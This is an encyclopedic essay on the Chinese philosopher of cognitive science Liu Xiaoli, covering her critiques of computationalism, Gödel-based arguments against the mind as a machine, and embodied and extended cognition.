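# Liu Xiaoli on machine minds, consciousness and the limits of computation

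## Liu Xiaoli's work and the idea that the mind is a computer

Liu Xiaoli (刘晓力) is a Chinese philosopher of cognitive science at the School of Philosophy of Renmin University of China in Beijing. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, artificial intelligence, linguistics, anthropology and philosophy, and its philosophers examine the assumptions these disciplines make. Liu writes mainly in Chinese. Her subjects include the limits of computation, the role of the body and its surroundings in thought, the scientific study of consciousness, and what kind of system could be a reliable moral agent, meaning something that can act on moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. The background to these questions is computationalism, the view that thinking is computation, where computation means manipulating representations according to rules.

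### Career and writings

Liu published 计算主义质疑 ("Questioning Computationalism") in the journal 哲学研究 (*Philosophical Research*) in 2003. Ren Xiaoming and Hu Baoshan (2007), both of Nankai University, defended computationalism in *为认知科学的计算主义纲领辩* ("In Defence of the Computationalist Programme in Cognitive Science"). They complained that Chinese scholars had criticised the view a good deal but studied it very little, and they chose Liu's article as representative of the criticism.

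By 2010 Liu was also working on extended cognition, the view that tools and surroundings can be parts of a thinking process, not just aids to it. She lectured on it at Tsinghua University that December, in a talk whose title presented the theory as cognitive science's challenge to philosophy. Tsinghua's *Philosophy of Science and Technology Salon Explores Cognitive Science's Challenge to Philosophy* identified her as director of Renmin's Institute of Modern Logic and Philosophy of Science and Technology.

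Liu has also studied the logician Kurt Gödel. In *哥德尔的概念实在论及其辩护策略* ("Gödel's Conceptual Realism and His Three Defense Strategies"), Liu (2019) examined his belief that numbers, sets and concepts exist whether or not anyone defines them. Gödel defended this belief by arguing that physics cannot do without mathematical objects, that holding the belief had helped him make his own discoveries, and that conventions about symbols cannot replace mathematicians' intuition of abstract truths. Liu concludes that, despite these arguments, Gödel never gave a satisfactory account of how people, whose experience is finite, come to know objects outside space and time.

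Liu's field is young in China. According to the People's Daily article *发展中国风格的认知科学哲学* (2017) ("Developing a Philosophy of Cognitive Science with Chinese Style"), Chinese scholars entered it only in the 1990s and were still mostly following and translating foreign work. Most relied on armchair reasoning and seldom cited experiments. Several philosophy departments had founded institutes or laboratories with "cognitive science" in the name, but usually staffed them from a single discipline.

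In 2018, Renmin University of China set up a body that addresses this last weakness. Renmin's *Interdisciplinary Cross-Platform for Philosophy and Cognitive Science* lists six research fields for it, including experimental philosophy, the study of perception, action and self-consciousness, and the logic, ethics and politics of artificial intelligence. Liu's Gödel article acknowledges funding from a Renmin project of the same name. Renmin does not credit anyone with founding the platform, so Liu is most safely described as a researcher it supported who had headed a neighbouring institute some years earlier.

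### The article of 2020 and its English version

Liu's broadest statement of her position is 哲学与认知科学交叉融合的途径, which appeared in the ninth issue of 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*) for 2020. *Approaches to the Interdisciplinary Integration of Philosophy and Cognitive Science* (Liu 2025), whose title is an exact translation of the Chinese one, appeared in the fourth issue of *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* for 2025 (pages 456–486), under the heading "Extension". The publisher makes the abstract public but requires a login for the rest, while the 2019 Gödel article is open in full.

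The article takes up one problem from each of three disciplines. In psychology, Liu asks what kinds of representation the mind uses and argues that those rooted in the body come first. In neuroscience, she proposes studying consciousness by combining first-person reports with third-person measurement. In artificial intelligence, she proposes that a reliable moral agent should be a human and a machine working as one extended system.

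The English text is not labelled as a translation or a revision, but the matching titles make it more likely a translation, perhaps with some updating. This matters most for the part on artificial intelligence. The Chinese article came out more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the English abstract refers to combining "top-down and bottom-up methods" in a cognitive architecture, which is the vocabulary of the older debate between hand-written rules and learning from data. The abstract does not mention language models, although the same issue includes an article by Wu Guolin and Li Xiaofen on large AI models and human labour (Frontiers of Philosophy in China, 2025). Liu's proposal is best read as a position from 2020 that she still held in 2025, rather than as a response to the systems of the years between.

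### What a Turing machine does

Computationalism needs an exact notion of computation, and the British mathematician Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised device that follows a finite list of rules. It has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. Every rule has the form "in state *q*, on reading symbol *s*, write symbol *s′*, move one square left or right, and go into state *q′*".

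Five such rules are enough to add two numbers if the user writes each number as a row of strokes, so that 2 + 3 appears on the tape as 11+111.

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | + | 1 | right | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | B |
| B | blank | blank | left | C |
| C | 1 | blank | left | stop |

The machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke. It passes over the first two strokes and changes the plus sign to a stroke, which leaves six strokes. In state B it moves on to the first blank square and steps back. In state C it erases the last stroke and stops, with five strokes on the tape. This takes eight steps, and adding any two numbers *a* and *b* takes *a* + *b* + 3.

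None of these rules refers to numbers. The machine reacts only to the shape of a mark, and a person could follow the table correctly without knowing that it was for adding. The rows of strokes still represent numbers, because when they are read as numbers, the rules always give the right sum. A representation, in the sense that matters for the mind, is an inner state that stands for something, such as a belief, an image, or a sense of where one's arm is.

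The power of the idea comes from Turing's design for a universal machine, which can imitate any Turing machine. It does this by reading the other machine's rule table, written on its own tape as a string of symbols. Ren and Hu give this result a central place in the history of computationalism, since the universal machine can reproduce the behaviour of any actual computer. The result also explains why one piece of hardware can run any number of programs.

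According to the Church–Turing thesis, no device can compute more than a Turing machine. The 2023 article *为什么是图灵？* ("Why Turing?") separates what mathematicians have proved about this from what they believe. They have proved that the most general known schemes of computation, including recursive functions and the lambda calculus, can all imitate one another and the Turing machine. They also believe that no future scheme will compute more, but they cannot prove a theorem about mechanisms that nobody has yet described. Gödel hoped to derive the thesis from axioms, and the logicians Dershowitz and Gurevich have since attempted this, but people would still have to accept the axioms.

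Gödel also thought, as Liu explains in the 2019 article, that the sharp concept of a mechanical procedure had existed all along and that Turing enabled people to see it clearly. Even if one rejects this view of concepts, an exact definition of "mechanical procedure" makes it possible to prove that certain tasks are beyond every such procedure. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine and every input, whether the computation will ever stop.

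### From calculation to thought

Piccinini's *The Resilience of Computationalism* defines computationalism as the view that cognition is computation. Computationalists hold that thinking is itself a process of the kind the table above describes, on a vastly larger scale. This is a stronger claim than that computers can simulate thinking, since computers can also simulate storms, and nobody concludes from this that storms compute. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, wants to stay dry, and picks up an umbrella. On the computationalist account, one inner state stands for the rain and another for staying dry, and the brain moves from these to the decision by rules that respond to the form of the states, much as the adding machine responds to the shape of its marks.

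Ren and Hu explain the appeal of this idea through the work of Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian-American cognitive scientist whose *Computation and Cognition* Ren helped to translate into Chinese. Pylyshyn observed that the useful generalisations about human behaviour refer to what people believe and want, yet only physical events cause bodies to move. The content of a belief is not a physical event, and people even act on hopes for things that never come to exist. He proposed that the brain encodes content in physical structures, as a computer does. An explanation can then work at three levels: biological, symbolic and semantic. In an electronic version of the adding machine, these would be the circuits, the strokes with their rules, and the numbers, and the machine would add correctly even though only the circuits cause anything to happen.

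Pylyshyn wanted a model of the mind to reach correct answers in the way that people do. One sign of this is that its effort grows with the size of the problem as a person's does. The stroke machine needs 503 steps to add 200 and 300, whereas a schoolchild who adds in columns deals with three columns. Both get 500, but measuring their time and effort would quickly show that they use different methods. Experiments can therefore bear on computationalism. A psychologist can time people on easy and hard versions of a task and rule out programs whose demands grow differently.

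Pylyshyn also distinguished thinking from the fixed equipment it runs on, which he called the functional architecture and which resembles the built-in operations of a programming language. His test was whether a function changes with what a person believes or wants. Some visual illusions persist even when people know they are illusions, which suggests that the architecture produces them. A guess about who is at the door changes with new information, so it belongs to thinking. Ren and Hu regard this distinction as Pylyshyn's main contribution, but they add that he, like other computationalists, avoided the hard questions of consciousness and emotion.

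Cognitive scientists built much of their work on the idea that the mind is a computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that logical operations could model the workings of neurons, which gave the comparison between brains and computing machines a basis in physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* dates the field's intellectual beginnings to the mid-1950s, when researchers in several disciplines began to base theories of mind on complex representations and computational procedures. A society and a journal followed in the 1970s. Computation gave psychologists a respectable way to talk about inner states, because they could write a proposed mental process as a program and run it.

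If thinking is rule-governed work on representations, then the right program should think, whatever the machine running it is made of. Early artificial intelligence researchers therefore tried to write the rules down. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, more cautiously defines artificial intelligence as the branch of computer science that investigates whether, and how far, cognition is computable. On that definition, computationalism is the hypothesis being tested, and evidence against it would also be a finding.

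### Liu's objections of 2003

Piccinini sorts the objections to computationalism into two types. Some critics argue that computation is not enough for some mental phenomenon, and others that neural processes have a feature that computations cannot have. The objections that Ren and Hu report from Liu's 2003 article are mostly of the first type, and they concern three limits.

One limit concerns knowledge. People solve ordinary problems using a great deal of background knowledge about the world and their culture. Liu described this knowledge as an indeterminate set and held that symbolic inference cannot produce most of it. In her view, even expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge of a narrow field as if-then rules, had this problem. Another limit concerns adaptation. Machines were worse than people at learning for themselves and dealing with their surroundings.

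Both were fair descriptions of the rule-based programs of the time, but they now look weak as objections to computationalism. Today's language models run on ordinary computers and have very broad background knowledge, which they acquired from training on text without anyone writing it down as rules. A Turing machine could carry out every step of their training and later operation, given enough time and tape. Liu identified a weakness in one style of programming, and computation covers far more than that style. In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, Miłkowski makes a similar complaint about practically all the popular objections, which he thinks attack an uncharitable or simply incorrect version of the claim that brains process information.

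The remaining limit is harder to dismiss. Liu held that consciousness has features that exceed logic and algorithms altogether, among them intentionality (being about something), self-reference, and emergence from the whole of a system. Ren and Hu still defend the programme, but here they accept that it has defects and advise its followers to pay more attention to complexity and to the mind as a whole. They may concede too quickly. A program can easily refer to itself, and many computed systems have properties that none of their parts has, so listing these features does not establish that any of them is out of a machine's reach. That would take a proof, and the best-known candidate comes from Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system (axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check) with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.

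## Gödel's theorems and the case against the mind as a computer

### The unprovable sentence

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any formal system F that can prove basic facts about addition and multiplication and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For every such F, there is a true arithmetical sentence G that F cannot prove.

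Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a number. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which F can express. He used this code to write an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove G.

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that F can represent, so F would also prove that G is provable in F. But that amounts to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and since G is true exactly when F does not prove it, G is true.

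This reasoning can be carried out within F, so F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out. F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

G is unprovable only relative to F. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line but has an unprovable sentence of its own. Such qualifications are easy to forget, and Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, classifies the misunderstandings of the theorem in arguments about minds and machines.

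### Lucas's argument and Putnam's reply

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a Turing machine. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets it out, starts with a machine built to produce truths of arithmetic. The machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, which someone with enough time and paper could write down as axioms and inference rules, so its outputs are the theorems of a formal system F. F cannot prove its sentence G, so the machine never produces G. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the person's mind is not that machine.

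An engineer could add G to the machine, but this makes a different machine with a different unprovable sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. He thought of it as a method for refuting any particular machine proposed as a model of the mind. The argument needs to show only one difference between the mind and that machine, not that minds are better than machines in general. Looking back on the original paper in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but that Gödel's gave him more because it involves truth as well as provability.

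Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who had himself described mental states as computational states of the brain, thought this was a misuse of the theorem. A person can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To prove more than F can, the person must know that F is consistent.

People can reasonably claim to prove that some systems are consistent. Lucas pointed to Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary number theory is consistent, which uses principles from outside that theory. But here F is supposed to capture everything the person could ever prove. If the person could prove F consistent, F would not capture everything they can prove, and the dispute is about whether people can do this for a system that can prove as much as they can.

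Being confident that a system is consistent does not prove that it is. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence G, which is then false. The logician Gottlob Frege published a system meant as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Anyone who had claimed to see that the Gödel sentence for Frege's system was true would have been wrong.

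Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, since people drop a contradiction when they notice it. An inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people reject some claims, such as that they live on Mars. This makes it unlikely that people are inconsistent in an obvious way, but someone's beliefs could still contain a contradiction buried so deep that nobody has yet drawn a conclusion from it.

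In *The Boundary between Mind and Machine*, Fei Dingzhou argues that Putnam's reply fails because F would have to prove its own consistency before it could prove the conditional. This seems to be an error, since one can prove "if A, then B" without proving A. Fei also objects that "G is true" is a claim about meaning, while F handles only symbols. But F can prove the conditional with G itself in place of "G is true", so Putnam does not need the word "true". If machines do not grasp meaning, that is a serious objection to computationalism, but it applies equally to a machine adding 2 and 3 and does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

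Lucas's argument has a further gap. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz restates the argument by taking F to be everything that follows from the mathematical sentences a person accepts. Constructing G by Gödel's method requires a description of F, so the person would have to know which system F is. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that the system might be far too complicated for anyone to describe. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but this is more a hope than an argument.

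Logicians have made Benacerraf's point exact in epistemic arithmetic, which is ordinary arithmetic with an added operator for "I know that". Fei cites Timothy Carlson's proof that an idealised knower can consistently know that it is some Turing machine, and William Reinhardt's proof that it cannot also know which one. Fei concludes that machines have poorer knowledge of themselves than people do. But no person can write out the program of their own mind either, so the results fit people and machines equally well.

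Whiteley made a related point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and consistently assert it, but nobody would infer from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. Being outside a system is sometimes an advantage, and a second machine can be outside the first just as a person can.

### Penrose's second attempt

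The British physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989, and in 1994 he offered a new version meant to work without independent knowledge that F is consistent. Bo Mou (2023), in *关于心灵、机器与真理的模态论证* ("The Modal Argument on Mind, Machine and Truth"), breaks it into six steps, roughly as follows.

Suppose that F proves exactly what a certain mathematician can prove. She accepts that whatever she can prove is true, so on this supposition all of F's theorems are true. Let F′ be F with the added axiom "I am F". This axiom is true on the supposition, so all the theorems of F′ are true too. The Gödel sentence of F′, G′, is therefore true, but F′ does not prove it. The mathematician has thus proved "if I am F, then G′". F proves everything she can, so it proves this conditional too. But F′ contains F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so it proves G′, which is a contradiction. Penrose concludes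 that she is not F.

The trouble is in the argument's principles. One is that whatever the mathematician can prove is true. Another is that when she has proved something, she can prove that she can prove it. These principles lead to a contradiction even without the supposition that she is a machine, as the sentence "The mathematician cannot prove this sentence" shows. If she could prove it, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. She therefore cannot prove it, but in reaching that conclusion she has proved it. John Myhill and Richard Montague established results of this kind in the early 1960s, and they mean that Penrose's contradiction is no reason to reject the supposition that the mathematician is F.

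The paradox resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), so logicians have tried to rescue the argument with theories of truth that avoid the liar. Peter Koellner used one such theory and found that it proves neither that the mind is a machine nor that it is not. Johannes Stern used another and derived the conclusion that the mind is not a machine. Koellner objected that Stern had considered only machines that output every truth of classical logic, including "λ or not λ" where λ is the liar sentence. Both men had agreed that human provability does not extend to such sentences, so a machine of that type fails to match the mind for a reason unrelated to mathematical ability.

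Bo argues that Stern's revised proof also fails. Bo suggests that the notion of what an idealised human mind could prove is still too unclear to support a proof on either side, and that settling the matter will require a strong form of Gödel's realism about mathematics.

In 2026, AI systems found machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so mathematical discovery in general no longer separates people from machines. These proofs do not refute Lucas, because each proved result is a theorem of the formal system used to check it, and his argument concerns a sentence that the machine's own system cannot prove.

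### Gödel's either-or conclusion and Liu's reading of him

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical questions that people can never decide.

Let K be the set of all arithmetical sentences that idealised people, who have unlimited time and make no mistakes, could ever prove, and assume that these sentences are all true. If some machine could list K, then K would behave like a consistent formal system and have a Gödel sentence that is true but not in K. The negation of that sentence is false, so it is not in K either. Even idealised people could therefore never prove or disprove the sentence. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that any machine could list K.

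This argument does not require anyone to know which machine they are or to prove that they are consistent, and it survives the objections to Lucas. Koellner's framework proves the either-or statement but leaves each half open. The argument cannot refute computationalism, since a computationalist can accept that people can never answer some questions.

To get from here to Lucas's conclusion, one needs a reason to believe that people can in principle answer every mathematical question. Gödel believed something like this, and in the 2019 article on his realism, Liu traces the belief to Leibniz, from whom Gödel took the optimistic view that there are systematic methods for solving all problems. Gödel kept this view after proving the incompleteness theorems, but they convinced him that a systematic method for solving every kind of problem could not be a mechanical algorithm. He looked to the analysis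 of concepts, which he expected to lead mathematicians to ever stronger axioms about infinite sets. After 1959 he spent about ten years reading the philosopher Edmund Husserl in search of a method for this analysis.

Liu also explains how Gödel used incompleteness against Rudolf Carnap, who held that mathematics is only a matter of conventions about symbols. Such conventions must be consistent, or they would permit any statement. By the second theorem, the system they define cannot prove its own consistency, so no one set of rules captures all of mathematics. The case against the computer model also requires that human mathematical ability exceed every set of rules, and Gödel's argument does not show this.

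Liu does not say in the article which half of Gödel's either-or statement she accepts, and she does not discuss Lucas or Penrose, but her assessment of Gödel bears on the choice. The first half becomes attractive if people have an intuition of abstract truths that grows without limit. Gödel held that this intuition rests on a second kind of data, different from sensation, which may reflect an aspect of objective reality. Liu objects that he never described these data directly or explained satisfactorily how they relate to mathematical intuition. She also thinks Gödel made no special contribution to phenomenology, Husserl's method. Someone who finds this intuition so obscure has little reason to base a case against computationalism on it, although Liu does not draw that inference herself.

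### Liu's wider objections and the Chinese defence

Gödel's theorem concerns what machines can compute. Whether thinking *is* computation is a separate question, and answering one does not settle the other. No machine can solve the halting problem for all programs, but there is no evidence that people can either, so this limit does not distinguish people from machines. A computer could also perhaps reproduce everything a thinker says and does even if the thinker was not computing, just as it can simulate a storm.

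Discussions of the subject often treat these questions as one. In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) describe a widespread conviction in cognitive science that the framework of computable functions cannot explain consciousness and agency. Someone might hold this view because they think no program could do what conscious beings do, or because they think a program could do it all without being conscious. Ren and Hu mention Penrose and John Searle together as critics who doubt that cognition is computable, but the two disagree about what programs could do. Penrose thinks there is mathematics that no program can do. In his "Chinese room" argument, Searle grants that a program could give all the right answers in Chinese but denies that running it would amount to understanding them.

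Liu's 2003 objections are mostly of the same kind as Penrose's. She claims that a certain kind of machine cannot handle background knowledge or adapt to its surroundings as people do. Ren and Hu cite her article four times, but they do not mention Gödel's theorem in the points they report from it. They end by commending the idea that cognition is "algorithmically incomplete", which sounds as if it came from Gödel, but they took the phrase from a 2004 article by Niu Yi and colleagues, not from Liu.

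Ren and Hu also include the brain's complexity among the obstacles they present alongside Liu's views. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have more recently argued that nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that they have shown only that this is practically impossible with present mathematics, which leaves open whether it is impossible in principle. His reply also works against the obstacle that Ren and Hu present.

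Liu's claim that consciousness exceeds logic and algorithms is more ambitious. One of the features she lists is self-reference, but Gödel's work counts against using it to support the claim, because his proof depends on a formal system's ability to express a sentence about itself. Another is "non-locality", which Ren and Hu quote without supporting argument. If it means quantum non-locality, it does little to support the claim, since an ordinary Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. Penrose saw this difficulty, so he looked for new physics with processes that no machine could compute.

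That leaves intentionality and emergence. For these, the claim is probably best read in Searle's way, to mean that an algorithm would not amount to consciousness whatever it did. Gödel's theorem can neither support nor undermine that claim.

Ren and Hu defend computationalism mainly by pointing to what it has made possible, rather than by rebutting Liu point by point. They argue that nobody can watch thinking directly, but researchers can write a program, run it, and check whether its behaviour matches a person's. They also credit computationalism with removing the sharp line between living and non-living things, and they expect further progress from artificial life, genetic algorithms and computing with DNA. Their argument gives a good reason to continue the research but a weaker reason to believe that the mind is a computer, because a research programme can be productive even if its central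 claim is false or only partly true.

Liu's objections do more damage to strong versions of computationalism than to weak ones. Ren and Hu describe a very strong version, proposed by the American philosopher and computer scientist Arthur Burks, which holds that a robot could perform all of a person's natural functions. A single function that no robot could perform would refute it. Piccinini defends a much weaker version, in which computation is a necessary and important part of explaining most cognition. He notes that critics have called computation insufficient to explain phenomena such as mathematical insight and consciousness. He points out that even if they are right, computation may still be part of the explanation of these phenomena, and may explain a great deal else.

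Piccinini admits a limit to this defence, which the philosopher Mark Sprevak pointed out to him. If computation turned out to play only a minor part in a few mental processes, computationalism would survive in name but would no longer be very interesting. To weaken it that much, Liu would need to show that ordinary perception, memory and action depend mainly on something other than computation, and neither Gödel's theorem nor a list of the features of consciousness can show this.

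## Thinking that depends on the body and its surroundings

Liu's alternative to the computer model is embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its activity, not only the brain. In the 2020 article, she interprets this view broadly to include people who think with the help of machines. She takes from psychology the problem of representation, in particular whether inner states structured like sentences are enough to explain what people think and do.

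### What the computer model leaves out

Psychologists who followed the computer model thought the body played little part in thinking. Ye, Ma and Yang (2018) explain in *Body and cognitive representation* that these psychologists took representations to be abstract symbols, unrelated to the body's build or its channels of sensation and movement. In the strongest version of this view, which Wilson and Clark describe in *How to Situate Cognition*, thinking happens inside the head, after perception and before action, and uses an inner grammar to combine word-like concepts.

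On this view, the arm in the umbrella example only carries out a decision the rules have already produced. But believing that the umbrella is by the door does not settle how far to reach or how wide to open the hand. A computationalist can reply that such details belong to the fixed equipment that thinking runs on, which Pylyshyn calls the functional architecture. Pylyshyn's own test makes this doubtful, since people grip an umbrella differently depending on whether they want to open it or hand it to someone. If the grip changes with what a person wants, at least some of its control belongs to thinking.

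Chinese psychologists have made similar criticisms. Chen and Ye (2020), in *意义的遮蔽* ("The Veiling of Meaning"), trace the difficulties of the older cognitive psychology to the absence of the body. Li (2008), in *Cognitive Revolution and Second-Generation Cognitive Science*, applies the criticism to connectionism too. Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections, so they do not need to write its knowledge down as rules. Li's criticism is harder to answer than Liu's 2003 objections about background knowledge and learning, because a network can learn a great deal from data and still have no body.

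### Embodied, embedded and extended thinking

Suppose a child adds 47 and 38 with a pencil. She counts 7 and 8 on her fingers, gets 15, writes down the 5, and puts a small 1 above the tens column. Then she adds 1, 4 and 3, and writes the 8 beside the 5 to get 85.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) defines cognition as *embodied* when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant causal role in it or physically make up part of it. By this definition, the child's thinking is embodied if her fingers do either. A body part can contribute causally to thinking without being part of it. The child's heart keeps her brain working, but nobody would call her heartbeat a step in the addition, while counting on her fingers seems to be one.

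Her thinking is *embedded* if it depends heavily on things outside her body. Writing the small 1 saves her from remembering it, and a psychologist who ignored the paper would overestimate how much she was holding in memory. All the thinking still happens in the child. On the *extended* view, writing the 1 and reading it again is part of the thinking, just as keeping it in mind would have been. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) includes calculating with pencil and paper and using a smartphone among its examples.

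Supporters of the embedded view and supporters of the extended view would both expect the child to make more mistakes without the paper. They disagree about whether to study the child alone or the child and the paper as one unit, which makes their dispute hard to settle by experiment.

### Liu's answer to the representation problem

A propositional representation, such as "the umbrella is by the door", works like a sentence. It is true or false, and its parts can appear in other thoughts. Liu accepts that people have such representations, but she wants psychologists to recognise another kind, perceptual representations based in the body, and to treat these as primary. For the umbrella, these would include how the handle looks from where the person is standing and where the person feels their arm to be. Liu holds that perceptual representations causally explain thought and action at the most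 basic level.

"Primary" most naturally means that sentence-like representations are built on the bodily ones. This would help with Pylyshyn's problem of how the content of a belief can move a body. The felt position of an arm changes when the arm moves, and it guides the next movement. A word-like symbol for "handle" has no such link to handles, but it could acquire one if a person's understanding of the word drew on seeing and gripping them.

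A rare medical case supports this proposal's claim about action better than its claim about sentence-like thought. In 1971 an illness left Ian Waterman, a young Englishman, without touch or a sense of his body's position from the neck down. His muscles still worked, but he could not control his movements until he taught himself to guide them by sight. So bodily representations seem basic to action. But Waterman could still reason and talk, which suggests that sentence-like thought does not need a constant supply of these particular representations once a person has acquired it, though acquiring it may require them.

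Liu is more moderate than theorists who try to do without representation. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, explains how attention to the surroundings can reduce the need for inner models. Suppose you want to speak to your best friend, who is the only other person in the room. You could compare a detailed inner picture of the room with a detailed memory of your friend, but it is much easier to look for signs of life and turn that way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a radical conclusion from such considerations in his essay "Intelligence without Representation". His robots connected sensing to movement fairly directly and checked their surroundings instead of a stored model of them.

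This works best for things that are present. Even in Rupert's example, you have to know that your friend is the only other person there. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast is responding to rain that has not fallen, which is hard to explain without an inner state that stands for the rain. Liu can explain it because she keeps representation and changes only which kind comes first.

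Barsalou (2007), in *Grounded cognition*, also bases thought on perception and the body. He proposes that thinking relies on simulation, in which the brain partly re-creates earlier perceptions and actions. Thinking about a hammer, for example, reactivates some of the brain activity involved in seeing and holding one. Perceptual representations can therefore stand for absent things as well as present ones. Barsalou rejects the traditional account of thinking as computation on abstract symbols, while Liu leaves room for sentence-like representations.

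Liu Xiaoli probably needs sentence-like representations. Liu Wenjuan, Li and Wang (2015), in *The Role of Sensory and Motor Information in Conceptual Representation*, report general agreement that sensory and motor information plays a part in concepts, but they leave abstract concepts for future research. Gripping handles could easily help someone understand "handle", but it is much harder to see what bodily experience could do the same for "infinite set". Liu Xiaoli's own account faces a question much like the one she put to Gödel about how people come to know abstract objects. Keeping sentence-like representations does not answer it unless she can also explain how they develop from bodily ones.

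The experimental evidence is mixed as well. In a well-known 1988 study, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, rated cartoons as funnier than people who held it between their lips. Seventeen laboratories repeated the study in 2016 and found almost no difference. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Dialogue between Mind and Body*, describe a wider replication crisis in research on how changes in the body affect higher thought. These failures do little damage to Liu's claim about action, but they weaken the case for extending it to judgement and reasoning. Zhang and Chen put more hope in interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat or hunger, which a growing number of studies connect with emotion and social understanding. Those studies do not yet provide the support Liu needs, because they show a close connection and she wants a causal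 account.

### Whether this replaces computation

Computationalism does not require thought to be based on sentence-like symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that the idea that people think in an inner language is only the most popular form of the theory. Connectionists and many computational neuroscientists do without it. A computationalist can also accept everything Liu says about bodily representations, because a brain that transforms them according to rules is still computing.

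Predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, shows how this could work. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either revises it or moves the body to make it come true. Dong and Chen (2022), in *Predictive Processing*, see the theory as a way to unite the two generations of cognitive science, because it combines layered computation with an active body.

Even the extended view is compatible with computation. Wilson and Clark argue that a computational process can run through the brain and its surroundings together. Their view has historical support, because Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The machine's tape corresponds to the paper, and the small 1 in the child's addition corresponds to a mark on the tape.

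Liu's account of representation is therefore better seen as a correction to the computer model than as a refutation of it. It counts against the version in which thinking works only on abstract symbols, but not against the general claim that thinking is computation.

### The notebook and Rupert's objection

The best-known argument for the extended view is in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". They argued that devices outside the body are sometimes part of a mind, and not only things it interacts with (Ramsey 2010, in a review of a later essay collection also titled *The Extended Mind*).

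Clark and Chalmers's main example is about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she remembered it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says without checking. If they are right, part of Otto's belief is in his notebook.

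They rely on their parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head, we should count it as thinking too. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* challenges this with a rival principle that favours the inside of the head. Roughly, one could equally well say that if we would not count a process as thinking when it happens outside the head, we should not count it when it happens inside. Choosing between the two principles would require already knowing whether minds extend.

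Rupert argues that something the mind depends on is not necessarily part of the mind. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Similarly, we may need to know about Otto's notebook to understand what he does, but this does not make it part of his mind. Rupert considers repairing the argument with a rule that two things form a single system when one is important enough for understanding the other, but he replies that this could produce an unmanageable number of systems, many lasting only moments. He thinks scientists should prefer the embedded view if it explains the facts equally well, because it requires less change to existing theory.

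This is a strong reply to any argument from dependence alone. But Clark and Chalmers also claim that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga. Rupert answers that the two work quite differently. People remember words better if they came up with them than if they only read them, and learning a new partner for a word can interfere with remembering the old one. Notebook entries show neither effect, so a psychologist who put both under "memory" would lose useful generalisations. A defender can reply that these details do not matter, since we would not deny beliefs to a Martian whose memory lacked them. That seems right about the Martian, but it shows only that Otto's notebook *could* be part of a mind, which Rupert grants. He doubts that counting it as part of one helps explain how people actually think.

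More recent writers have looked for a stricter test. Zhao (2026), in *Is the Metaverse an Extension of the Mind?*, sets out three questions: whether the process is cognitive, whether the tool is a constituent of it, and whose cognition it is. Zhao applies them to Paul Smart's proposed example of extended cognition, HoloFoldit, a mixed-reality version of a protein-folding game. Critics have challenged Smart's answer to each question.

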